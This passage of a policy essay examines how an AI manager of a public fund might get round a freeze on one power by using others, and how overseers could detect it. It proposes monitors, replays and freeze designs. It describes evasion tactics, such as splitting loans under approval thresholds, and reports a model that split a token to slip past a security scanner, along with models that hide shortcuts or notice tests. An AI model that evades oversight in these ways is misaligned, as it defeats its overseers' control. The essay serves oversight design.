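In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) opposes a merger unless other changes come with it. Today, when earnings fall short, the reserve can run out and the draw has to shrink. With a single account, the state could keep drawing at the same rate and spend money that the constitution now protects. Keithley therefore thinks the proposal protects government spending more than it protects the fund. It would also not guarantee the residents' dividend, part of which lawmakers have been diverting to the state budget. Keithley would accept a merger if the same amendment reserved half of each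 draw for residents and capped state spending based on the size of the private economy. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a broader compromise.

The size of the draw is also in dispute. To pay out 5 per cent and keep up with inflation, the fund has to earn about 7.6 per cent a year. It earned less than that in five of the last ten years, including two with losses, according to *Growing the Permanent Fund is good, but it forces decisions* (Persily, 2026). In March 2026, a state senate committee was considering a cap of 4.5 per cent. That would leave more in the fund, but for several years the state would have to make up the difference with higher taxes, lower spending or a smaller dividend.

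Merging the accounts would not remove all of a manager's influence. The fund would still need cash on the day of the draw, so the liquidity formula would still apply. The draw would also depend on estimates of what private assets are worth, but because it would use a five-year average, overvaluing them by $10 billion in one year would add only $100 million to each of five draws.

### Emergency lending to Greek banks in 2015

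The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, but it has no authority over their taxes or spending. Even so, its decisions about lending to Greek banks in 2015 affected a choice Greece was making about its taxes and spending.

Banks normally borrow from the euro area's central banks against collateral. A solvent bank that runs short of good collateral can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance, and the national central bank bears the risk. The ECB's Governing Council can object to such lending by a two-thirds majority and can set a ceiling below which it will not object.

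Transparency International EU (2017) reconstructed the events of 2015. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for ordinary loans because it no longer expected Greece to complete a review of its bailout programme. Greek banks came to rely on emergency lending. Savers who feared that Greece would leave the euro kept withdrawing money, and the ECB's Governing Council kept raising the ceiling on that lending. On 26 June the government broke off talks with its creditors, and the prime minister called a referendum on their terms for 5 July. On 28 June the Council left the ceiling unchanged, and the government closed the banks.

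Greek voters rejected the terms. On 6 July the Council again left the ceiling unchanged and adjusted the deductions it required from the value of collateral, as the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) announced. Euro-area leaders and Greece agreed on a new programme on 12 July, and the Council raised the ceiling on 16 July.

The ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015) mentioned both the referendum and the end of the old programme when it announced the decision of 28 June. At the press conference recorded in Draghi and Constâncio's *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (2015), the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, defended the decision by saying that these events had changed the value of the collateral. The rules allowed emergency lending only to solvent banks with adequate collateral, and much of what Greek banks could offer depended on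 the finances of the Greek state. When the talks failed and a default to the International Monetary Fund became likely, that collateral was worth less. Draghi (2015) gave the same explanation in a letter to two members of the European Parliament.

Draghi also said that some people had wanted the bank to cut emergency lending to zero, which would have brought down the Greek banking system at once. He noted that savers withdrew €8.1 billion in June while central bank lending to Greek banks rose by €10.3 billion. By July, the euro area's central banks had about €130 billion at stake in Greece, more than all private deposits there. Some outside observers agreed with him. Coppola Comment's *The Great Greek Bank Drama, Act I* (2015) argued that raising the ceiling on emergency lending would have helped the Greek government and lowering it would have helped the creditors, so leaving it unchanged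 was neutral. On this view, the government should have restricted withdrawals much earlier.

The economist Charles Wyplosz rejected this defence in the World Economic Forum's *Has the ECB made a mistake with Greece?* (2015). He argued that a central bank's core task is to keep the banking system afloat, and that it must accept losses to do so. Losses on the emergency loans would in any case have fallen on the Bank of Greece. He expected the freeze to turn a slow run on the banks into a panic and force Greece out of the euro, a decision unelected officials had no mandate to make. Greece stayed in the euro, but only after its banks had closed for three weeks and it had reached an agreement with its creditors.

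The economics blog Mainly Macro (2015) went further and called the freeze a punishment for the referendum. It also objected that the solvency argument was circular, because the creditors could make Greece insolvent by withholding money and then cite the insolvency as a reason to withhold more. Transparency International EU blamed the legal framework more than the ECB's motives. But it found that the ECB had not announced its decisions to raise the ceiling, and that the resulting uncertainty gave the bank and the other creditors considerable leverage. Draghi accepted part of this criticism, saying that secrecy had been meant to protect individual banks in trouble and that there was no reason for it when a whole banking system needed help.

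Both sides accept that the value of the collateral depended on what Greece and its creditors decided. The ECB could therefore have made the same decision on 28 June whether it was following its rules or wanted to punish Greece for the referendum, so the decision alone can't show its motive. It is also hard to say how much the bank closures contributed to the agreement, since the Greek state was running out of money as well.

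An AI manager could leave its overseers with the same puzzle. Suppose its risk rules require it to hold fewer easily sold assets whenever the legislature seems likely to approve a payment the manager considers unaffordable. It could follow those rules exactly and still raise the price of the payment. It might not even have to trade, which would leave overseers no transaction to question. If a planned payment grows from $30 billion to $40 billion and the manager leaves its cash at $30 billion, the loss rises from nothing to $2.5 billion.

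## Detecting that one power is standing in for another

A single loan, purchase or fall in cash rarely shows why the manager acted, because each has ordinary explanations. Overseers learn more by comparing what the manager did with an estimate of what it would have done without the freeze. Economists have methods for making such estimates about banks and investors, and overseers of an AI manager can also run a copy of it. Nobody has tried any of these methods on a frozen fund manager. The figures in the examples below are invented unless they are attributed to a named source.

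### A monitoring procedure

The overseers could proceed in four steps:

1. Before any freeze, they record a baseline for each power. For share lending, this is a forecast of how many of each company's shares the fund will have on loan on the record date, who will have borrowed them and how far such forecasts usually miss. They also record how the manager plans to vote.
2. During the freeze, they measure how far the manager's use of each remaining power departs from its baseline.
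3. They compare companies where the freeze binds with similar companies where it does not, which removes changes that would have happened anyway.
4. They check whether the outcome they meant to block came about regardless.

Somebody other than the manager should make the forecast, because a manager that predicted heavy lending could later lend heavily without departing from its baseline. A written lending policy also helps, at least with human managers, who mostly follow theirs. Li and Zhu found that, compared with funds that had no published policy, the rise in recalls before record dates was 10.3 percentage points larger at funds that said they generally recall shares to vote and 4.3 points smaller at funds that said they generally do not.

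A baseline can already contain substitution if the manager has learned to keep shares on loan to sympathetic investors in case of a freeze. The overseers would then need a baseline from before the manager's first freeze, or a comparison with other large owners.

A fall in an activity can matter as much as a rise. The banks that kept their risk after the Volcker rule did so partly by hedging less. It also matters if an expected fall doesn't happen, such as when the fund can't vote but its recalls of lent shares still show the usual small rise before record dates.

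The third step is harder if the freeze covers every company, but the freeze still constrains the fund more at some companies than at others. The fund's votes decide nearly everything at a company where it owns 60 per cent and rarely matter where it owns 3 per cent. Keppo and Korte's study of the Volcker rule relied on the same kind of comparison.

The comparison can understate substitution, though. In the leakage model, a manager with a target for the whole economy responds to a freeze by making more use of its other powers at every company. If lending rises by 30 per cent at the frozen companies and by 20 per cent at the others, the estimated effect of the freeze is only 10 percentage points.

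### Estimating leakage

Suppose the overseers freeze the fund's votes at half of its companies, which they choose by lot. They then count how many of the proposals that the manager favoured passed:

| Companies | Before the freeze | During the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's votes frozen | 80% | 68% |
| Fund's votes not frozen | 80% | 83% |

The rise at the second group suggests that such proposals had become a little more popular for other reasons. Without a freeze, about 83 per cent would probably have passed at the frozen companies too, so the freeze lowered the figure by 15 points. To find its direct effect, the overseers recount the earlier votes without the fund's shares. Only 50 per cent of the proposals would have passed, so the freeze should have lowered the figure by 30 points. This gives

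leakage = 1 − (actual fall / direct effect) = 1 − 15/30 = 50%

If the overseers had ignored the comparison companies, they would have measured a fall of only 12 points and put leakage at 60 per cent. The estimate also relies on the manager's stated voting plans, which the manager could misreport. With 400 proposals behind each figure in the table, the 95 per cent confidence range for leakage is wide, from about 23 to 77 per cent, and halving its width would take four times as many proposals.

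The manager may not have caused all of this leakage. More of the other shareholders may vote when the fund abstains, much as foreign branches in Britain took over lending from regulated banks. If the overseers can find out who voted the lent shares, they can recount again without the votes on shares that the manager lent beyond its baseline. If 62 per cent of the proposals would then have passed, the extra loans account for 6 of the 15 percentage points that substitution restored, and the other 9 came from another route or from other people.

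### What to measure on each route

All the routes described earlier have measurable effects, but none of these effects proves substitution. The last column of this table lists details that would make an ordinary explanation less likely.

| Frozen power | What to measure | Ordinary explanation | More suspicious if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Shares on loan, and recalls, near record dates | A dividend date, or demand from short sellers | The borrowers usually vote the manager's way |
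| Voting | New stakes in companies that own shares in the company holding the vote | A good investment | The new company changes its position on the vote |
| Trading | Special dividends, buybacks and sales of divisions at companies the fund controls | Spare cash | Similar companies outside the fund's control do nothing of the kind |
| Lending | Repos, swaps and purchases of newly issued bonds | Routine cash management | The fund is the only buyer, or accepts terms nobody else would |
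| Disbursement | Cash, and money tied up for years, before budget votes | Better returns elsewhere | The payments the manager expected had not changed |

Overseers can also look at cases where the ordinary explanation is weakest. To limit the effect of returns by borrowers, Li and Zhu repeated their test on stocks in rising demand among borrowers, who had little reason to return them. Recalls were still 1.1 percentage points more likely in quarters with a record date, close to the 1.3 points for all stocks.

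### Sequences of permitted steps

Checking actions one at a time would miss a manager that combines permitted steps. Suppose a reviewer has to approve any loan of more than 500,000 shares. The manager makes 50 loans of 210,000 shares each, through several lending agents, and recalls them after the record date. None of the loans needs approval, but together they move 10.5 million votes, enough to pass the merger in the earlier example.

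OpenAI saw its long-running model get round a security check in a similar way. A scanner had blocked the model's program because it contained an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program join them when it ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess what outcome a series of actions is leading towards. Its new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

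The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and "an unsanctioned strategy" as separate things that monitoring should detect. Substituting one power for another can be such a strategy even when every step is authorised.

For a fund, it makes sense to group actions by the decision they could affect. The overseers would collect everything the manager did that could affect one shareholder meeting or budget vote, using any of its powers or any company it controls, from well before the record date until the last loan ended. The drawback is that almost any collection this large will contain something odd.

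### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the overseers examine 10,000 meetings in a year, about as many as Norway's fund votes at, and the manager has used a workaround at 20 of them. Their test detects 80 per cent of workarounds and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of ordinary meetings. It flags 16 of the 20 workarounds, but also 499 of the 9,980 ordinary meetings. So only 16 of the 515 flagged meetings, about 3 per cent, involved a workaround.

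A flag has some value, since a flagged meeting is about 15 times as likely as an average one to involve a workaround. But it would be a poor basis for accusing the manager or removing its powers altogether.

Watching more signals can make the problem worse. If the overseers investigate whenever any of five independent signals responds, and each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they will flag 23 per cent of ordinary meetings, or more than 2,200. Requiring signals to agree works better. Two independent tests as good as the first would both respond to about 13 of the 20 workarounds and 25 ordinary meetings, so a third of the flags would be right. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real signals are seldom independent. A takeover bid, for example, can increase share lending and share purchases at the same time.

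### Testing many meetings together

A pooled test checks whether the manager's behaviour has changed overall, not at which meetings it changed. Pooled tests do better than tests that try to identify the meetings, because a consistent shift accumulates across meetings as chance variations largely cancel out.

If the manager uses no workarounds, the test above should flag about 500 of the 10,000 meetings, with a standard deviation of 22. If it uses workarounds at 500 meetings, the expected number of flags rises to 875. Fewer than half of those flags are correct, so a flag proves little about any one meeting, but a total that far above 500 would almost never occur by chance.

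With only 20 workarounds the total is 515, and pooling all the meetings doesn't reveal them. The overseers have to pool only the meetings where a workaround would be most useful. For share lending, those are the meetings where the overseers expect a close result. If all 20 workarounds fall among 200 such meetings, the test flags 25 of them instead of the usual 10. The standard deviation is now about 3, so an excess of 15 is strong evidence of workarounds. The overseers must choose the group in advance, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one with too many flags by chance.

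The 1.3-point shift in recalls gives an idea of how much data a subtler change requires. Let p₁ and p₂ be the recall rates in two groups of loans. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if there is none, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

loans. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

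Li and Zhu could usually see only that a loan had ended. In a given quarter 36.1 per cent of loans ended, mostly because borrowers returned the shares. Detecting a rise from 36.1 to 37.4 per cent requires about 21,600 loans in each group. Lenders themselves recalled about 6 per cent of loans, and detecting a rise from 6 to 7.3 per cent requires only about 5,800 in each group. Overseers with access to the manager's own records would know who had ended each loan, so they could detect the same 1.3-point rise with about a quarter as many loans.

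They may not have even that many. If the freeze covers half of 10,000 companies and the fund has one loan at each, there are 5,000 loans in each group. Comparing the change at frozen companies with the change at the others involves four groups instead of two, so each group needs twice as many loans, about 11,000. By comparison, Li and Zhu had 657,977 observations.

The formula also treats the decisions as independent, but a single AI system would make all of them. One software update could change its lending at thousands of companies on the same day. If the update coincided with the freeze, a larger sample would not help distinguish their effects.

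### Running the manager again without the freeze

Overseers can put an AI manager back in the same situation and change one thing, which nobody can do with a human manager. They would save its complete state, including its instructions and memory, along with the data it received. They could then start 100 copies from the morning of the freeze, telling 50 that voting is frozen and leaving voting open for the other 50. None of the copies would have access to the real fund.

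Suppose 31 of the frozen copies lend more than 10 million shares to supporters of the merger, and only 2 of the other copies do. The freeze almost certainly caused the difference, since the two groups otherwise started out the same. The overseers need many copies because language models choose their words partly at random, so one frozen run and one unfrozen run could differ by chance. They can make as many runs as they are willing to pay for. Collecting a sample of 5,800 per group from real meetings might take more than a year, but the overseers could get one with 11,600 runs.

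Replay could also show which aspect of the freeze changes the manager's behaviour. The overseers could tell only some copies the reason for the freeze. They could also freeze a power that the manager had no plans to use. If its lending still changed, the manager would be reacting to the announcement rather than to the loss of its votes.

OpenAI has used replay for a related purpose, to test new safeguards. It reconstructed a small set of internal sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and reran them with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also noted that a rerun does not always repeat the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

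The reconstruction is a bigger problem for a fund. Recorded data are accurate only until a copy does something that the real manager did not. If a copy lends 10 million shares, borrowing fees should fall and opponents of the merger may respond, but the recording contains neither effect. The larger the fund, the more of the economy reacts to it. Replay is therefore most reliable for the first decisions after a freeze. To follow a copy for a year, the overseers would need a simulated economy, and they could mistake the simulation's errors for the manager's choices.

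The manager may also recognise a replay as a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. In one evaluation, the models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they did so in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions studied. A replay of genuine fund data should look more realistic than an invented test, but a copy of the manager might notice that its orders never move a price.

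Overseers can test the accuracy of their replays by replaying a freeze that has already happened and comparing the copies' lending with the real manager's. If the copies lend far less than the real manager did, the replays understate substitution, whether because the copies recognised the test or because the simulation was poor. This check works only after a real freeze, and only if the manager has not also been hiding its real loans.

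### The manager's reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. If the manager wrote that lending to certain investors would get the merger through despite the freeze, that would be better evidence of its purpose than any pattern of loans. The overseers would learn much less from finding no such statement.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced them by slipping hints into test questions and looking at cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to Exame. These are old models, and the measure may be too strict. Exame also cites Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, other measures rated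 more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the written reasoning was exposed to a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly). According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before,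 which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

These rates affect how much the overseers can infer when the manager's reasoning doesn't mention a workaround. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a set of loans was a workaround, and they find no mention of one. If the manager leaves out 11.2 per cent of its workarounds, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. If it leaves out 36.4 per cent, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. If it leaves out three quarters, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, the chance is still 16 per cent. The rates come from tasks very different from fund management, so the overseers would have to measure the manager's own rate, perhaps using replays in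 which they already know that it used a workaround.

Overseers could easily repeat the mistake in Google's training run. If they found an admission and asked the developers to train the manager until it stopped writing such things, the manager might keep using the workaround without leaving that evidence. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, which is meant to keep the reasoning useful. The blogger also takes Google's results to show that the new model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If the same were true of the fund's manager, a complicated workaround would be harder to hide than a simple one.

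Seeing the reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In a security simulation, AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the reviewer missed 19 per cent of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments, the reasoning helped reviewers catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. A sensible precaution would be to have one reviewer judge the manager's actions before another reads its reasoning, and to use a model from a different developer for at least one of them.

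*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Using lawful loans in place of the frozen power would be such a case, because the loans themselves break no rule. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems through their actions and visible reasoning are weakening.

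### What public filings show

Outsiders could run some of these tests if they had the data, but American disclosure rules still leave large gaps, even though they cover share lending in unusual detail. The most useful document is Form N-PX, in which mutual funds list their votes. For votes since July 2023, funds must also report how many shares they had lent and not recalled by the record date, as Li and Zhu explain, so an investigator can see how many votes a fund gave up at each meeting. The form does not name the borrowers, and funds file it only once a year, so the figures can appear more than a year after the vote.

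Form N-PORT, which lists a fund's holdings, shows the value of each holding on loan. Funds report these figures monthly, but the public sees only those for the end of each quarter. A two-week loan has about a 15 per cent chance of spanning the end of a quarter, so most loans timed to a record date would never appear in the public figures. The SEC decided in 2024 to publish the figures monthly, then postponed the change, and in February 2026 proposed to keep publication quarterly, according to National Law Review's *Fast Track to Fine-Tuned*.

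Rule 10c-1a would go further by requiring reports on individual share loans, but it is not yet in operation. Lenders or their agents would send the details to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, and FINRA would publish some of them. Reporting was due to begin in January 2026, but a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the combined economic effect of this rule and a related one on short selling. McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Provides Two-year Extension On Short Sale Reporting And Securities Lending Compliance* (2026) gives the new dates as 28 September 2028 for reports to FINRA and 29 March 2029 for publication. Corso's *SEC Tees Up Revised Short Sale, Securities Loan Rules* (2026) reported on 20 November that the SEC has told the White House it plans to revise both rules, so these dates may also change.

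Share trades are much easier to trace. American exchanges and brokers already report orders and trades to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the SEC (2026) proposed in November to bring under its direct control. A regulator could use it to follow a sale of 10 million shares to a supporter of the merger, but would have no comparable record if the manager lent them instead.

None of these rules was written for a public fund that owns most of an economy. Its overseers would need full records of every loan, including the borrower, the dates and who ended it, and they would have to start collecting them before the first freeze.

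## What a freeze should cover, and what it costs

Good records help overseers catch substitution after it has happened, but the wording of the freeze decides how much of it is possible in the first place. Overseers can forbid an instrument ("the manager may not vote"), an effect ("the manager may not change who controls this company or how its merger vote ends") or a purpose ("the manager may not do anything meant to replace its votes"). In the merger described earlier, which fails by 15 million votes to 25 million if the fund abstains, these orders give different answers:

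| What the manager does | Ban on the instrument | Ban on the effect | Ban on the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the fund's 60 million shares | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lends 10.5 million shares to supporters so that they can vote | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lends 5 million shares to supporters, and the merger still fails | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Lends shares to short sellers for the fee, and supporters happen to buy enough of them to win | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

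A custodian's software can enforce the ban on the instrument by rejecting every voting instruction. Enforcing the ban on the effect requires a forecast of how other people will vote, and enforcing the ban on the purpose requires evidence of why the manager acted.

### Banning an instrument

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, has long banned companies from voting their own shares, because directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. Section 160(c) of the state's *General Corporation Law* extends the ban to shares held by another corporation if the company holds a majority of the votes for that corporation's directors.

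*Speiser v. Baker* (Allen, 1987) describes how two businessmen, Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker, stayed just outside the majority test. They owned 18 per cent of Health-Chem, and a second company, Health Med, owned another 42 per cent. Health-Chem itself owned 95 per cent of Health Med's equity, but in preferred shares that carried only about 9 per cent of Health Med's votes unless Health-Chem converted them into ordinary shares, which it never did. The two men held the rest of Health Med's votes, so together they controlled 60 per cent of the votes at Health-Chem. The dispute reached court after they fell out.

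Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, accepted that the majority test did not literally apply and that businesses need to be able to rely on literal wording. But the section also bars votes on shares "belonging to" the company. Allen interpreted that phrase by its purpose and refused to dismiss the claim that Health Med could not vote, because the structure as alleged did nothing except weaken the public shareholders. The claim survived only because he was willing to look beyond the precise majority test.

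In the fund's case, a freeze that banned only voting would not cover any of the loans, purchases and sales described earlier. It would also block harmless votes, such as votes to reappoint an auditor.

### Banning an effect

A fund with 60 per cent of the shares affects the merger whether it votes or abstains, so the overseers have to say which result counts as undisturbed. They might choose the result of a vote by whoever owned the other 40 million shares on the day of the freeze. The manager would then need approval for anything that could add to those votes or change who holds them. This would catch loans and friendly sales, but it would also delay a large sale that the fund needed to raise cash. It would also miss effects that appear only after the freeze, such as a director's gratitude for a loan.

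Limits on effects are easier to enforce when they are written into the terms of the shares. Staff answers published by the SEC (2017, last updated November 2026) give an example involving the 5 per cent disclosure rule that TCI faced at CSX. An investor may hold preferred shares that could convert into more than 5 per cent of a company, but whose terms prevent it from converting past that level. This cap can spare the investor from reporting, but only if it is truly binding. Signs of this are that nobody can waive the cap, that the company's governing documents contain it, and that it also applies to affiliates and later owners.

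A voting freeze could work in a similar way. Delaware allows a company's charter to make a share's voting rights depend on outside facts, including a decision by any person or body. Companies in the fund's portfolio could issue it a special class of shares that lose their votes whenever the overseers declare a freeze, whoever holds them at the time. Lending 10.5 million such shares to supporters of the merger would then transfer no votes. The fund would earn less from lending, because short sellers need to borrow shares identical to the ones they sell. Each company would also have to change its charter before the first freeze.

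### Banning a purpose

Tax authorities face a problem similar to the overseers', because a taxpayer can often rearrange a deal to fall just outside a specific rule. Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance rule. Canada's rule lets the authorities deny a tax benefit if the taxpayer arranged a transaction to obtain it and the result defeats the aim of the law.

In 2023 Canada's Supreme Court applied this rule to Deans Knight, a company with roughly C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions from an earlier business. Canadian law restricts the use of such losses after someone acquires control of a company, which normally means a majority of the votes. An investor paid C$3 million for a stake that it could convert into most of the equity but only 35 per cent of the votes. A contract also restricted what the company could do without the investor's consent, and the investor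 found a new, profitable business for it. The court held that this amounted to acquiring control and denied the deductions. A dissenting judge argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test based on votes so that businesses could predict how the law would apply to them.

The judgment came about 15 years after the deal. Such a delay matters less in tax, where the government can still collect the money with interest, than in a merger, where it can't easily separate the two companies so long afterward. A purpose test is therefore better at deterring or punishing a workaround than at stopping it in time.

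The court also needed to know the aim of the loss rules. Overseers could simplify later disputes by stating the freeze's aim in the order, for example that "the other owners should decide this merger".

### What BlackRock and Vanguard stopped saying

American ownership rules also contain a purpose test. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a company can file a short report if it does not hold the shares with the purpose or effect of influencing control. Otherwise it must file a longer, more expensive one. BlackRock and Vanguard, the world's two largest asset managers, often own more than 5 per cent of a company.

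On 11 February 2025, SEC staff warned that an investor might lose the right to use the short form if it pressured executives, for example by hinting that it would vote against directors unless the company changed executive pay. The investor could still explain its views and how they might affect its votes. Skadden's *Prepare for Changes to the Shareholder Engagement Process* (2025) notes that the staff also withdrew earlier guidance on talks about pay, governance and social issues.

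BlackRock paused its meetings with companies and restarted them the following week, opening each by describing itself as a passive investor, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Resumes Talks With Companies Following SEC Guidance* (2025). Vanguard also paused its meetings and had resumed them by 3 March with a similar opening statement, according to Kerber's *Vanguard resumes stewardship meetings after reviewing SEC guidance* (2025).

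The meetings became rarer and less informative. BNN Bloomberg's *BlackRock, Vanguard scale back company talks as new guidance bites* (2025) reported that BlackRock held 2,584 meetings in the year to June 2025, down 28 per cent. Vanguard met 356 companies from April to June, down from 640 a year earlier. Fund managers often only listened. Consultants said the guidance had also quietened talks about ordinary subjects such as directorships, and companies found it harder to predict how their largest owners would vote.

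The guidance was probably not the only cause of the decline, although one adviser said it was. BlackRock's figure covers seven months before the guidance, and both firms were already pulling back in response to political criticism. But BlackRock counted just over 2,300 meetings in all of 2025, so there is no sign of a quick recovery.

In September 2026, almost 19 months after the original guidance, the staff listed some conversations that would not by themselves disqualify an investor from using the short form. For example, investors can ask a company to clarify its filings, or explain a past vote when the company asks. By then, investors had adapted by sending agendas in advance and giving disclaimers, according to Mondaq's *New Schedule 13D And 13G CFIs Aim To Clarify The Impact*. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications Of Shareholder Engagement* explains that the distinction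 between sharing views and using votes as leverage still applies.

An AI manager could easily recite a disclaimer, so overseers should give it little weight. The SEC took a similar view in an October 2026 report on investors who had coordinated over climate policy before ExxonMobil's 2021 shareholder meeting. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) explains that circumstantial evidence can show an unspoken agreement to vote together even if the investors deny having one. The SEC's report came more than five years after the vote, and it expressed serious concerns, but the SEC took no enforcement action.

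### Substitutes that the law permits

Overseers can also list acceptable substitutes in advance, which is roughly what American law does for federal borrowing. Congress limits the total debt. When the Treasury reaches the limit, it can use "extraordinary measures" to keep paying the government's bills. One involves a retirement savings fund for federal employees, which holds roughly $300 billion of special government debt that the Treasury normally renews every day. If the Treasury stops renewing $10 billion of it, the total debt falls by $10 billion, and the Treasury can borrow that amount from the public instead. Once Congress raises or suspends the limit, the law requires the Treasury to restore the fund, including the lost interest.

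In 2025 the Treasury began using such measures on 21 January. The measures and tax revenue covered the government's bills until Congress raised the debt limit in July. The measures clearly weaken the limit, but the law names them, the size of the funds limits how much room they can create, and the Treasury has to reverse the largest ones.

A freeze on the fund's trading could permit substitutes on similar terms. For example, the manager might be allowed to reduce its exposure to a bank by letting up to $2 billion of loans expire, provided it reported each one. But permitted substitutes make it less urgent to resolve the underlying problem. Congress has often settled debt limit disputes only when the Treasury's extraordinary measures were about to run out.

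### What each power does while frozen

Abstaining is the simplest default for frozen votes, but it can leave a meeting short of the minimum attendance. Section 160(c) avoids this by excluding the barred shares from the attendance count. A special law could do the same for the fund's shares. Proportional voting also keeps meetings valid, but it makes lending shares to supporters more effective.

Another option is to give the votes to the people who ultimately own the fund. Vanguard lets investors in some of its funds choose a policy for voting their portion of the shares. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors took part in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. An earlier Vanguard description of the programme put the number eligible at nearly 22 million, so about 2 per cent took part. They held $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets, or about 3.8 per cent. If citizens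 directed that percentage of the fund's 60 million votes, they would cast about 2.3 million, and the overseers would still need a default for the rest.

At Vanguard, investors holding 28 per cent of the participating assets chose the fund's own voting policy. During a freeze, the overseers would have to remove that option because it would give votes back to the manager. *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* (Goswami, 2025) describes one difficulty, working out which investor owns which shares. A public fund could avoid it by giving every adult an equal portion.

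The overseers could instead give the votes to a trustee, but the manager must not be able to take them back. Under the SEC's rules, an investor that has delegated its votes still counts as an owner if it can recover them within 60 days. Appointing a second copy of the manager would not help either, because it would probably vote the same way. According to Georgeson, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, Vanguard has divided its voting between two teams, and observers believe it did so partly to comply with limits on combined holdings. A similar division would make little difference for an AI manager unless the second system had different training and instructions.

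A freeze on trading could limit the manager to buying and selling shares in proportion to their weights in a published index. If the fund receives $1 billion in dividends and a company makes up 0.5 per cent of the index, the manager buys $5 million of its shares, however it rates the company. But a company can raise its own weight by issuing shares, so directors friendly to the manager could use the rule to draw money from the fund. The manager should therefore need approval to buy new shares from companies the fund controls.

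Fixed loan balances keep the number of lent shares where it was before the freeze. If 4 million of a company's shares are on loan and a borrower returns half a million, the lending agent lends out another half million. The manager cannot add votes or recall them, and it should not choose the new borrower either. Payments can follow a default formula, such as 4 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, until the legislature decides otherwise.

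The following table combines these defaults with limits on the routes described earlier. It is a proposal, and no fund has tested it.

| Frozen power | Default state | Limit on trading | Limit on voting | Limit on lending | Limit on disbursement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Index weights | – | Approval for special dividends, buybacks and large asset sales | Cash collateral only in deposits and short-term government debt | Scheduled payments only |
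| Voting | Abstain, and leave the shares out of the attendance count | Index weights in the company and its large shareholders | – | Fixed balances until after the record date | None |
| Lending | Fixed share loans; short renewals of other loans on existing terms | No repos, new swaps or purchases of newly issued bonds | Approval for votes on borrowers' debts | – | No payments that replace a loan |
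| Disbursement | Formula payout | Enough cash for the next payment; no new long-term commitments | Approval for special dividends and customer rebates | No change in loan terms before a budget vote | – |

Most of these limits need to apply only where the freeze does. If the overseers freeze votes at one company, the manager can keep trading and lending normally at thousands of others, except those that own large stakes in that company.

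### Why a broader freeze may protect less

If every freeze halted most of the fund's business, overseers would hesitate to order one. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, H the harm it would cause, L the leakage and C the cost of the freeze. If leakage lets the same share of the harm through, a freeze is worth ordering when

p(1 − L)H > C

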